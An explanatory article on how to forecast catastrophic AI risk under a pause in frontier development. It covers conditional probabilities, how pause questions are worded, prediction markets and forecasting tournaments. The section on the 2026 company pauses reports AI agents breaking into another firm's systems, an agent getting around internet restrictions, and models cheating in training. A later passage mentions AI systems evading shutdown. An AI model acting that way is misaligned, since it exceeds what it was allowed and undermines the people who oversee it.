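# Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk under a pause in AI development

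## What is being estimated: the risk of catastrophe with and without a pause

Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk under a pause estimate how likely a global disaster would be if the developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, deliberately stopped or slowed their work. A pause may be voluntary or required by law or treaty, may cover one developer or every developer in the world, and may last from a few weeks to decades. Such a forecast means little without an estimate of the probability of the same disaster if development continues. Much of the difficulty comes from comparing estimates that concern different disasters, years or pauses. Few published forecasts consider a pause.

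### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Roll a fair die and the chance of a 1 is one in six. Now suppose that the die has landed on an odd number. Only 1, 3 and 5 remain, and the chance of a 1 rises to one in three. The general rule, writing P(A|B) for "the probability of A given B", is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

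For the die that is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3 again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three meanings of probability: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom decays. Forecasts of AI risk are probabilities in the second sense. Forecasters rarely calculate the risk given a pause by dividing the probability that a pause and a catastrophe both happen by the probability of a pause. They usually imagine a world in which the pause has happened and judge the risk there directly. This is legitimate because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ratio may not match the everyday idea of "given that", and some theorists treat conditional probability as the basic notion instead of defining it by the ratio. Someone who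 thinks a pause is impossible can't use the ratio, since it would mean dividing by zero, but may still have a sensible view of what a pause would do.

Forecasters need to estimate both the risk of catastrophe under a pause, P(C|pause), and the baseline risk without one, P(C|no pause). The difference between these probabilities does not by itself measure the effect of the pause, because pauses tend to happen in worlds that already differ from the rest. For example, a frightening accident may be what brings a pause about.

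### What a headline "probability of doom" contains

The two numbers combine into an overall probability of catastrophe by a simple identity:

P(C) = P(C|pause) × P(pause) + P(C|no pause) × P(no pause).

The overall risk of catastrophe is the average of the risk with a pause and the risk without one, weighted by how likely each case is. As an example, three invented forecasters all consider the same pause, a two-year worldwide halt to training any system more capable than today's best.

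| Forecaster | Chance of the pause | Risk under the pause | Baseline risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 4% | 12% | 9.6% |
| Boris | 80% | 7% | 20% | 9.6% |
| Chen | 30% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Ada's overall figure is 0.30 × 4% plus 0.70 × 12%, or 1.2% plus 8.4%. All three forecasters therefore have the same "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, of 9.6%, even though they disagree about a pause. Chen thinks a pause would change nothing. Boris thinks AI without a pause is far more dangerous than Ada does, and reaches the same total only because he expects a pause.

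The overall figure can also change without anyone changing their mind about AI. If treaty talks go well and Ada raises her probability of a pause to 60%, leaving her other two numbers alone, her overall risk estimate drops to 7.2%. A newspaper would be wrong to report that she has become more optimistic about the technology, because she has only changed her estimate of how likely a pause is.

A reader who knows only a forecaster's overall risk and chance of a pause can still put bounds on the baseline risk. The baseline is at most the overall risk divided by the chance of no pause, and it reaches that ceiling if a pause would remove the danger completely. If a pause would not make things worse, the baseline is also at least the overall risk. For Ada, who has an overall risk of 9.6% and gives a pause a 30% chance, the baseline is therefore between 9.6% and 13.7%. Boris has the same overall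 risk but gives a pause an 80% chance, which raises the ceiling to 48%. For a given overall risk, the range of possible baselines is wider when the forecaster thinks a pause is more likely.

People who object to the term p(doom) often complain that it doesn't specify which risk is being estimated. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several quantities that go by the name, including the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the chance that it does so within a century or two, and the chance that people die soon after superintelligence arrives, given that it does arrive. Only the last is conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is very pessimistic about AI, also objects to the term. His first reason, in a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning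 the risk given that people do some particular thing. His second is that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, as Ada, Boris and Chen do.

The thread's original post proposes at least separating the overall risk from the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. The second quantity differs from the baseline risk, which supposes only that there is no pause. Safety research, ordinary regulation and company caution would all continue without a pause, so a forecast of the baseline risk should count them. One commenter points out that developers will use the techniques available at the time, which may be safer, so a forecast that assumes present techniques could greatly overstate the danger.

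### Absolute and relative reduction

The benefit of a pause can be stated as an absolute or a relative reduction in risk, as is done for treatments in medicine. The glossary of *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* defines baseline risk as the risk of an event without the treatment. The absolute reduction is the baseline risk minus the risk with the treatment, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is that difference as a share of the baseline. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* (Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Lowering a risk from 10% to 5% and lowering it from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the absolute reduction is five percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

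People, including doctors, reliably find the relative figure more impressive than the absolute one. Zacher and colleagues recall a 1995 British warning that a new generation of contraceptive pills raised the risk of dangerous blood clots by 100%. The absolute risk rose from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Women stopped taking the pill, and abortions increased.

Baseline estimates of AI risk differ by much more than baseline risks do between most groups of patients. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups whose final median probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. Suppose one person from each group, holding that group's median estimate, agrees that a ten-year worldwide halt to frontier training would halve the risk. The absolute reduction would be 10 percentage points for the first person, from 20% to 10%, and 0.06 points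 for the second, from 0.12% to 0.06%.

The sceptic and the worried person agree on the proportion by which a pause would cut the risk, but the worried person, whose baseline risk is 20% compared with the sceptic's 0.12%, thinks the pause is about 167 times as valuable. Convincing the sceptic that pauses work better would not close that gap. Even if the sceptic believed a pause would eliminate the risk, the reduction would be 0.12 percentage points, whereas the worried person expects 0.2 points from a pause that cuts the risk by only a hundredth. The same limit applies in medicine, where *How effective are common medications* notes that baseline mortality is often so low that no drug could reduce it much in absolute terms.

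One advantage of a relative reduction is that it sometimes carries over from one group to another. Statins cut the risk of a first heart attack by about 20% across patients with quite different risk factors, according to Zacher and colleagues, so a doctor can apply that percentage to any patient's baseline risk. There is no particular reason to expect the same of a pause. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and one who puts it at 20% are probably imagining different disasters, and a pause might greatly reduce the risk of one and do little about the other. Multiplying the worried group's percentage reduction by the sceptics' baseline would produce an estimate that nobody holds.

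### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

C needs a precise definition. A common threshold, used in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, which at today's population is more than 800 million deaths. Extinction is the death of everyone. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that his team elicits forecasts of catastrophe and extinction separately.

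Existential catastrophe is the hardest of the terms to define. A reader's comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* quotes the definition in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and adds that the literature generally counts disempowerment too. Extinction would therefore count, as would a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines. An engineered plague that kills one person in six is a catastrophe by the 10% rule, but it is not existential if the survivors rebuild.

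Because the categories overlap only partly, a pause can reduce the risk of one and barely change the risk of another. In the invented example below, most of the 10% risk of catastrophe comes from AI-assisted plagues that leave survivors, and most of the 6% risk of existential catastrophe comes from AI systems taking control without mass death. The example compares two versions of a five-year worldwide halt to frontier training, one in which governments use the time to strengthen defences against plagues and another in which researchers use it to learn how to keep AI under control.

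| Outcome by 2100 | No pause | Pause, time goes to plague defences | Pause, time goes to AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% die within five years) | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction | 2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | 6% | 5.8% | 3% |

Plague defences halve the risk of catastrophe but reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by only about 3%. Work on control does nearly the reverse. A claim that "a pause halves the risk" could therefore be right for one of these outcomes and badly wrong for the other. The date also matters, because a pause that only postpones the danger lowers the risk before 2040 much more than the risk before 2100.

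The estimate also depends on whether it covers catastrophe from AI alone or from any cause. AI might help prevent a natural pandemic, so a pause could lower the risk from AI while raising the risk from other causes.

### What forecasters suppose, and how they answer

Of the three kinds of condition used in the literature, only one is a pause. Questions of that kind specify a deliberate halt or slowdown, including its scope and length. Much more often, the condition is a narrower restriction. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) gives an example: if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse, what is the chance of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people? Comparing that estimate with one for the same release with the safeguards in place gives an estimate of the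 safeguards' effect, but not of what would happen if nobody trained GPT-7.

The remaining kind of condition is slow progress for any reason. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for instance, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to suppose either that AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030 or that it can match or surpass the best humans. Progress could be slow because governments stopped it, because methods stopped improving, or because chips or investors' money ran out. If methods have stopped improving, nobody is close to building a dangerous system. Under a pause, somebody may be, and a developer who ignores the rules could build it. A low risk under slow progress is some evidence that a pause would help, but how much depends on whether the speed itself is what makes AI dangerous.

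Forecasts are also collected in different ways. A panel is a fixed group of people who answer a series of questions over months or years, usually with written reasons. A tournament adds competition, and often scoring or debate. Some panels and tournaments include both AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments. A survey collects answers once. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters gave probabilities conditional on hypothetical test results. The headline result of a panel or survey is usually the median, or middle, answer.

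In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for seven cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 7% likely. A conditional market cancels the trades and returns the money if its condition is never met, so the price is supposed to reflect the event's probability given that condition. Markets need a fair number of people willing to trade on each question, whereas a survey organiser can put any question to as few as eighteen people.

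### What the numbers are for

People want these estimates because a pause delays medicines and economic growth, has to be enforced, and may give the lead to whoever does not comply. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger argues that anyone debating such a policy already relies on a forecast but hardly ever states it. Stating the forecast allows a rough test. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and K is the loss from the pause in the same units, the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than K/L in absolute terms.

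Say that a ten-year halt costs one two-hundredth as much as the catastrophe would, so that K/L is 0.5%. On the worried forecaster's 10 points the pause passes twenty times over, and on the sceptic's 0.06 points it fails by a factor of eight. Make the pause ten times cheaper and both say yes, though the sceptic only just. The relative reduction was 50% throughout and could not have settled any of it. (How to value the loss of everyone who might ever have lived is another matter, and it can swamp the rest of the sum.)

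All this assumes that the pause itself causes the absolute reduction in risk. Abaluck calls conditional forecasts, if accurate, a key input to a cost-benefit test of this kind. He would have regulators halt frontier development when the forecast danger gets too high and lift the halt once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down. But he concedes that a decision-maker really wants to know how much a given policy would change the risk. A high risk if development continues shows that some action is needed, but not which one. He thinks forecasts of a policy's effect are harder to get because they will depend heavily on the policy's details.

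## Defining the pause in the question

Pauses differ widely in scope and length. A question for forecasters therefore has to describe a specific pause in enough detail that two readers would imagine roughly the same thing.

### Abaluck's five components

Abaluck thinks a conditional forecast should be as specific as a contract on a commercial prediction market. He lists five things that every forecast must specify and fills them in for his GPT-7 example.

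| Component | Abaluck's biological disaster |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access (open to outside programmers) before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, e.g. training to refuse dangerous requests, identity checks for high-risk biology queries, and tiered access |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
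| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Anywhere in the world; human deaths |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for" or a substantial contributing factor |

A but-for factor is one without which the disaster would not have happened. A substantial contributing factor only has to have helped a good deal, so a plague might still count even if its makers could probably have created it without GPT-7.

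Even this example has gaps. The safeguards are listed after "e.g.", so it isn't clear whether the condition holds if OpenAI trains the model to refuse but does no identity checks. The time left for a disaster to happen also depends on the release date, ranging from seventeen months after a release on 1 January 2028 to twelve months after one on the last day of May. The condition can't come true if OpenAI never names a model GPT-7.

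For a pause, the conditioning event takes much more work to define than the other four components. Unlike a product release, which one company carries out on one day, a pause requires many people to stop doing something for a period, and it has to end. The question has to specify who stops, which activities they stop, the threshold above which the rule applies, the start date, the length, how compliance will be checked, the rule for restarting, and the alternative to which the pause is compared.

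### How each detail changes the answer

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year that development continues as it is. Of this, 1.6 points come from systems that nobody has built yet and 0.4 points from misuse of existing ones. Over ten years the baseline risk is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%.

If every developer stops work on new systems for the first five years, and then resumes with the danger just as it was, the risk is

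1 − (0.996⁵ × 0.98⁵) = 11.4%.

The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to change one detail at a time and see what happens to the 11.4%.

| Detail | A different but reasonable reading of "a five-year pause" | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | One company, the source of a quarter of the danger from new systems | 16.6% |
| Activities | Training stops, but developers still use and release what they have already trained, so the yearly risk during the pause is 1% | 14.0% |
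| Threshold | A cap on computing power; methods improve, and the yearly risk under the cap climbs from 0.4% to 1.2% | 13.2% |
| Start date | The pause begins in year eight, so only three years of it fall inside the ten | 14.2% |
| Verification | Developers responsible for half the danger from new systems carry on in secret | 14.9% |
| Restarting | Work resumes only after safety research has halved the yearly risk | 6.8% |
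| Restarting | Work resumes on a fixed date with a stockpile of faster chips, and the yearly risk jumps to 3% | 15.8% |

The length of the pause matters more than any of these. With a two-week pause instead of a five-year one, the risk is 18.2%, 0.05 percentage points below the baseline.

The row for a single company probably overstates the benefit of a pause. It is based on the assumption that the other companies carry on as before, but they might well speed up or hire the people whose work has stopped.

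A pause could set its threshold by computing power or by capability. Inspectors can check how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but a fixed limit allows more capable models as methods improve. A limit on capability avoids this problem, but nobody knows how capable a model is until it has been trained.

The start date of the pause affects the forecast. "If a pause begins before 2035" covers both a halt next January and one in December 2034, and forecasters who expect dangerous systems by 2030 will give very different answers for the two. The day governments announce a pause is also different from the day AI development stops.

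The lowest figure in the table and one that is nearly the highest assume the same five years of pause but different rules for restarting. A pause that ends when the danger has fallen is a different policy from one that ends after a set time. Abaluck's rule, which ties the restart to the forecast risk of resuming, is sensible policy but makes forecasting hard, because it leaves the length of the pause open and dependent on other people's future forecasts.

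Two forecasters who agree completely about what a pause does can still report different benefits if they expect different things to happen without one. The 18.3% figure assumes that, without the pause, development continues at a risk of 2% a year, so the pause lowers the total risk by 6.9 points. Another forecaster may expect companies to slow down anyway, so that the yearly risk is 1.4% both without the pause and after it. For that forecaster, the same five-year pause lowers the total risk from 13.2% to 8.7%, or 4.5 points.

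### A usable question and a defective one

A pause question needs to specify these eight details as well as Abaluck's outcome, deadline, place and causal role. Below is an invented question that specifies all of them, next to the kind of wording people use in conversation: "If AI labs pause frontier development for safety reasons before 2035, how likely is an AI catastrophe?"

| Detail | Defective wording | Usable wording |
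|---|---|---|
| Who stops | "AI labs" | Every company, university and government in the world |
| Activities | "frontier development" | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and internal use or release of any model not on sale on the start date; safety tests on models already on sale may continue |
| Threshold | "frontier" | Any model that has used more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, all stages included |
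| Start | "before 2035" | 1 January 2028 |
| Length | None | Five years; the condition fails if any developer breaks the rule for more than 30 days in total |
| Verification | None | Inspectors with access to all large data centres publish a finding every three months, and their findings settle the matter |
| Restarting | None | The ban lapses on 31 December 2032, whatever the state of safety research |
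| Alternative | None | No such ban before 2048; companies and governments otherwise do whatever the forecaster expects of them, short voluntary pauses included |
| Outcome and place | "an AI catastrophe" | More than 10% of the people alive worldwide at the start of some five-year period die within it |
| Deadline | None | 1 January 2048 |
| Causal role | "AI" | The deaths would not have happened without the actions or assistance of an AI system |

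The deadline falls fifteen years after the ban lapses so that a pause that only postpones a disaster isn't counted as preventing it. Forecasters give two forecasts, one assuming the ban and one assuming the alternative.

Someone could still object that the usable version excludes a treaty that fails in its fourth year, though treaties that fail may be the most likely kind. That exclusion is a choice about which pause to ask about, and readers can at least see it. In the defective version, the phrase "for safety reasons" is also a problem, because the effect of a halt depends little on its motive, and motives are hard to check.

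### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused parts of their work, which provides real cases for testing some wordings of the question.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company said it paused mainly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

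OpenAI paused several kinds of work in August, for different lengths of time. It stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored part of that work "fairly quickly". It also held back its largest planned training run while smaller-scale training continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

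The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed on 1 October, eleven days after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

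Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes how the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for unreleased models "for several weeks". By the end of August most of its reinforcement learning was running again, though some high-risk environments were still off. It had also stopped outside cyberattack tests of its unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own.

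The table compares these events with five wordings, ignoring deadlines. The broadest comes from *AIPAUSE*, a contract on the American exchange Kalshi. Two come from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether companies would pause a model because they had detected dangerous capabilities, and the page also listed a question about pausing "all training runs above a certain size". The other two are invented.

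| Wording of the condition | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab pauses training on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lab pauses a model because it detects dangerous capabilities | Probably, since Astra's abilities were one of the reasons | Doubtful: the trigger was an agent getting past a restriction | Doubtful: the triggers were incidents in tests |
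| A lab announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size | Doubtful: the largest run waited, and smaller ones went on | Probably, if "most capable" counts as a size | No: it chose environments by risk |
| A lab stops all training of its most capable models for at least 14 days | No: some Astra training continued | No: it lasted 11 days | No |
| Every developer in the world stops | No | No | No |

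The 14-day minimum doesn't work well on its own because it would include the narrower August pause and exclude the broader September one.

The companies didn't describe this as a halt to AI. OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* said the aim was "not to stop progress", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, which means putting safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which would require government and industry to coordinate. Only the first kind had happened. A September post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, agreed that there had been "substantial pausing", but nothing close to what the campaign group PauseAI means by a pause, which would be far broader and last longer.

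The same post says that Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about this time, and guesses that its training had finished a while earlier. If so, a forecaster who takes "pause" to cover releases and one who takes it to cover only training would disagree about whether Anthropic was pausing in the week it said it was.

Each company chose its own restart date, and outsiders learned of it late. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Counting from the press coverage of 27 September to that disclosure would give a September pause of 26 days instead of eleven. According to the same report, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting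 its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

Press reports are an unreliable substitute for inspection. Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks", but Anthropic's own statement covers only the higher-risk environments used on those models. A forecasting question could therefore resolve yes based on the article but no based on the company's statement.

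### Kalshi's lab-pause market

In December 2024, Kalshi opened a market on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's DeepMind would pause research for safety reasons before 1 January 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* has a copy of the market's page from February 2026. Under the short rules on that page, the market resolves to yes if any of the four labs pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons", as verified by The New York Times. The market closes early if that happens.

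The full contract is even looser. It covers a pause in development or training on any model, "or any other AI research, for safety reasons", and sets no minimum length, size or share of the company's work. Taken literally, it would count a pause of one afternoon. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new monitoring procedures, staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within thirty minutes that an alert is false. Any such pause in a training run would meet the literal criterion if Kalshi learned of it.

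A trader reasonably complained on the market's page in January that the question was "so weird", since companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns. For example, Anthropic's August statement describes a freeze in April 2026 on all changes to its production training environments, which lasted about a month while staff repaired flaws that encouraged models to cheat. It is arguable whether this freeze counts as pausing "any other AI research", but a literal reader could easily think it does.

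Yet ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) gave a price of 10% on 3 June, after that freeze, and Solflare's undated listing, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed 13%. Traders may not have known about the freeze, or may have expected Kalshi to require something closer to a real halt. Kalshi also bars employees of the four labs and anyone with material inside information from trading, so the people who knew most about a quiet pause could not lawfully move the price.

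These prices also reflected little trading. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in the previous day and about $5,000 in total. The February copy had shown $27,258, so the two sites must count volume differently, but both totals are small.

OpenAI's August pause fits the contract on any natural reading, since the company stopped part of its training and gave safety as the reason. The remaining doubt is about which source counts. The contract lists the four companies' own releases alongside The New York Times, so OpenAI's statement should be enough, but a trader who read only the short rules would look for an article in the newspaper. Kalshi may also review any outcome at its sole discretion. The 3 June price predates the pause, so it doesn't show how the exchange judged it.

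The market can still be useful as a bet on company announcements, but it would make a poor condition for a forecast of catastrophe. If almost any interruption counts as a pause, a pause is nearly certain, and the risk under a pause is almost the same as the overall risk. The forecaster therefore learns nothing about how stopping development would change that risk.

### When the condition is unlikely

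A stricter definition has the opposite problem, because nothing close to a worldwide five-year ban has ever happened. Late in 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a pause on all training runs above a certain size was 0.1%, partly because the question's deadline was only a few weeks away. Even so, forecasters who had to assume such a pause would happen were being asked to imagine a very unusual future and work out for themselves what had caused it.

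The arithmetic is the same weighted average as before, now taken over the routes by which a pause might arrive:

P(C|pause) = the sum, over all routes, of P(route|pause) × P(C|pause and route).

Two more invented forecasters, Dana and Emil, agree that a worldwide five-year halt would leave a 12% risk of catastrophe if it followed a terrible AI accident, because the accident would show that dangerous systems already existed. They also agree that the risk would be 3% if the halt came from treaty talks with no accident. Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that a pause, if it happened, would follow an accident, while Emil puts that chance at 20%. Dana's risk under the pause is therefore 0.8 × 12% plus 0.2 × 3%, which is 10.2%, and Emil's is 4.8%. Dana's estimate is more than twice Emil's, even though they agree about the risk in each scenario.

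The less likely the condition, the less evidence forecasters have for choosing these weights, and the more the spread of a panel's answers may reflect different assumptions about politics. The median of those answers doesn't correspond to any particular pause. Even the pauses of 2026 came about in a way that a forecaster might not have thought of a year earlier, after a company's own agents broke into another firm during what was meant to be a test.

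An organiser can specify the route in the question, for example by supposing that the ban follows an accident that killed ten thousand people. Another option is to ask for the probability of each route and a forecast given that route, and do the averaging afterwards. This would have shown that Dana and Emil disagree only about the 80% and the 20%. Both remedies lengthen the questionnaire, and each added detail makes the supposed scenario even less likely. At the least, an organiser can ask forecasters to write a sentence on how they think the pause came about before they give a number.

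## Choosing forecasters and asking about small probabilities

Even when a question about a pause is fully specified, the answer depends heavily on which forecasters are asked. Forecasters can't expect a pause to remove more risk than they think exists without one. Estimates of AI risk differ between groups of careful, well-informed people by a factor of more than five in one study and more than a hundred in another.

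### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons and disease. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, while other accounts swap the figures. The swap doesn't affect the results below, which are medians for each group.

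Over four stages, participants wrote down probabilities with their reasons, then discussed and revised them in teams. Catastrophe had its usual meaning, but as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, a fall in the human population below 5,000 counted as extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
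| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the figures for all causes. The AI figures are in a later report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

All of these are overall risks, because nobody asked the participants to assume that there would be no pause. Few people expected one in 2022, so the overall risk and the baseline were probably close. If they were equal, a halt that has to remove half a percentage point of risk to be worthwhile, as in the earlier example, would have to cut the risk of AI catastrophe by about 4% of the median expert's estimate, or 23% of the median superforecaster's.

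Some of the gap may reflect how readily participants expect disaster in general, more than their judgement about AI. According to the summary, those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war.

The organisers paid people for persuading each other, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this is puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions that wouldn't be resolved soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

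Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the others, also blames the format. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says the organisers spread the time for persuasion over 59 questions when a few central disagreements needed it. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and says many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype.

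The tournament also ended before ChatGPT appeared. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Metaculus estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023. The institute asked a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds. Four years on, the XPT is still the best comparison of the two kinds of forecaster, but its estimates of the risk are old.

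### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for being right. This doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay, and survival would provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. If humanity reaches 2100, that outcome favours a 0.38% forecast of extinction by then over a 3% forecast by a ratio of only 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

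The XPT partly addressed this problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

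This matters for pause forecasts because a pause will either happen or not, so at least one of the two conditional forecasts, risk with a pause and risk without one, can never be checked against an outcome. Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for both.

Choosing forecasters by how well they predict other people's views has a weakness, though. In the XPT, the participants who did this best also gave lower estimates of every risk. That doesn't necessarily mean the lower estimates are better, because most of the group's estimates were low, and someone whose own view is near the middle of the group will find the group easier to predict. The experiment on checkable questions doesn't settle whether people who predict others' views well are also accurate about events eighty years away.

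### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up project on a narrower subject. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited eleven sceptics, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

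Existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
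|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, though not mainly because of the sceptics. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. One of them dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or stop in AI research now seemed more likely. Similarly, the overall risk estimated by Ada, the invented forecaster, fell when she raised her probability of a pause. The concerned group's 20% therefore already partly reflects the possibility of a pause, and their baseline risk without one must be somewhat higher.

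The project's main task, which 22 people worked on for two months, was to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift people's long-run estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and concerned forecasters would become less worried if it was no. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned forecaster, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5%.

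The groups' strongest cruxes also differed. The concerned participants' cruxes were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A pause that gave alignment research five more years would therefore seem worthwhile to the concerned group but would not resolve the sceptics' main uncertainties.

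The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%). They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

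The deadline in a pause question therefore affects how forecasters judge the pause. A forecaster who expects the dangerous period to fall in the 2040s can see how a ten-year halt might change what happens in it. One who spreads the danger over a millennium sees very little risk before 2100, so the halt could remove very little, and may doubt that a ten-year delay would matter by 2450. A later deadline would bring the two forecasters' baseline risk estimates together, but their answers would probably no longer be useful for judging the pause.

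Nor did a low number mean indifference. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### What selection does to the baseline

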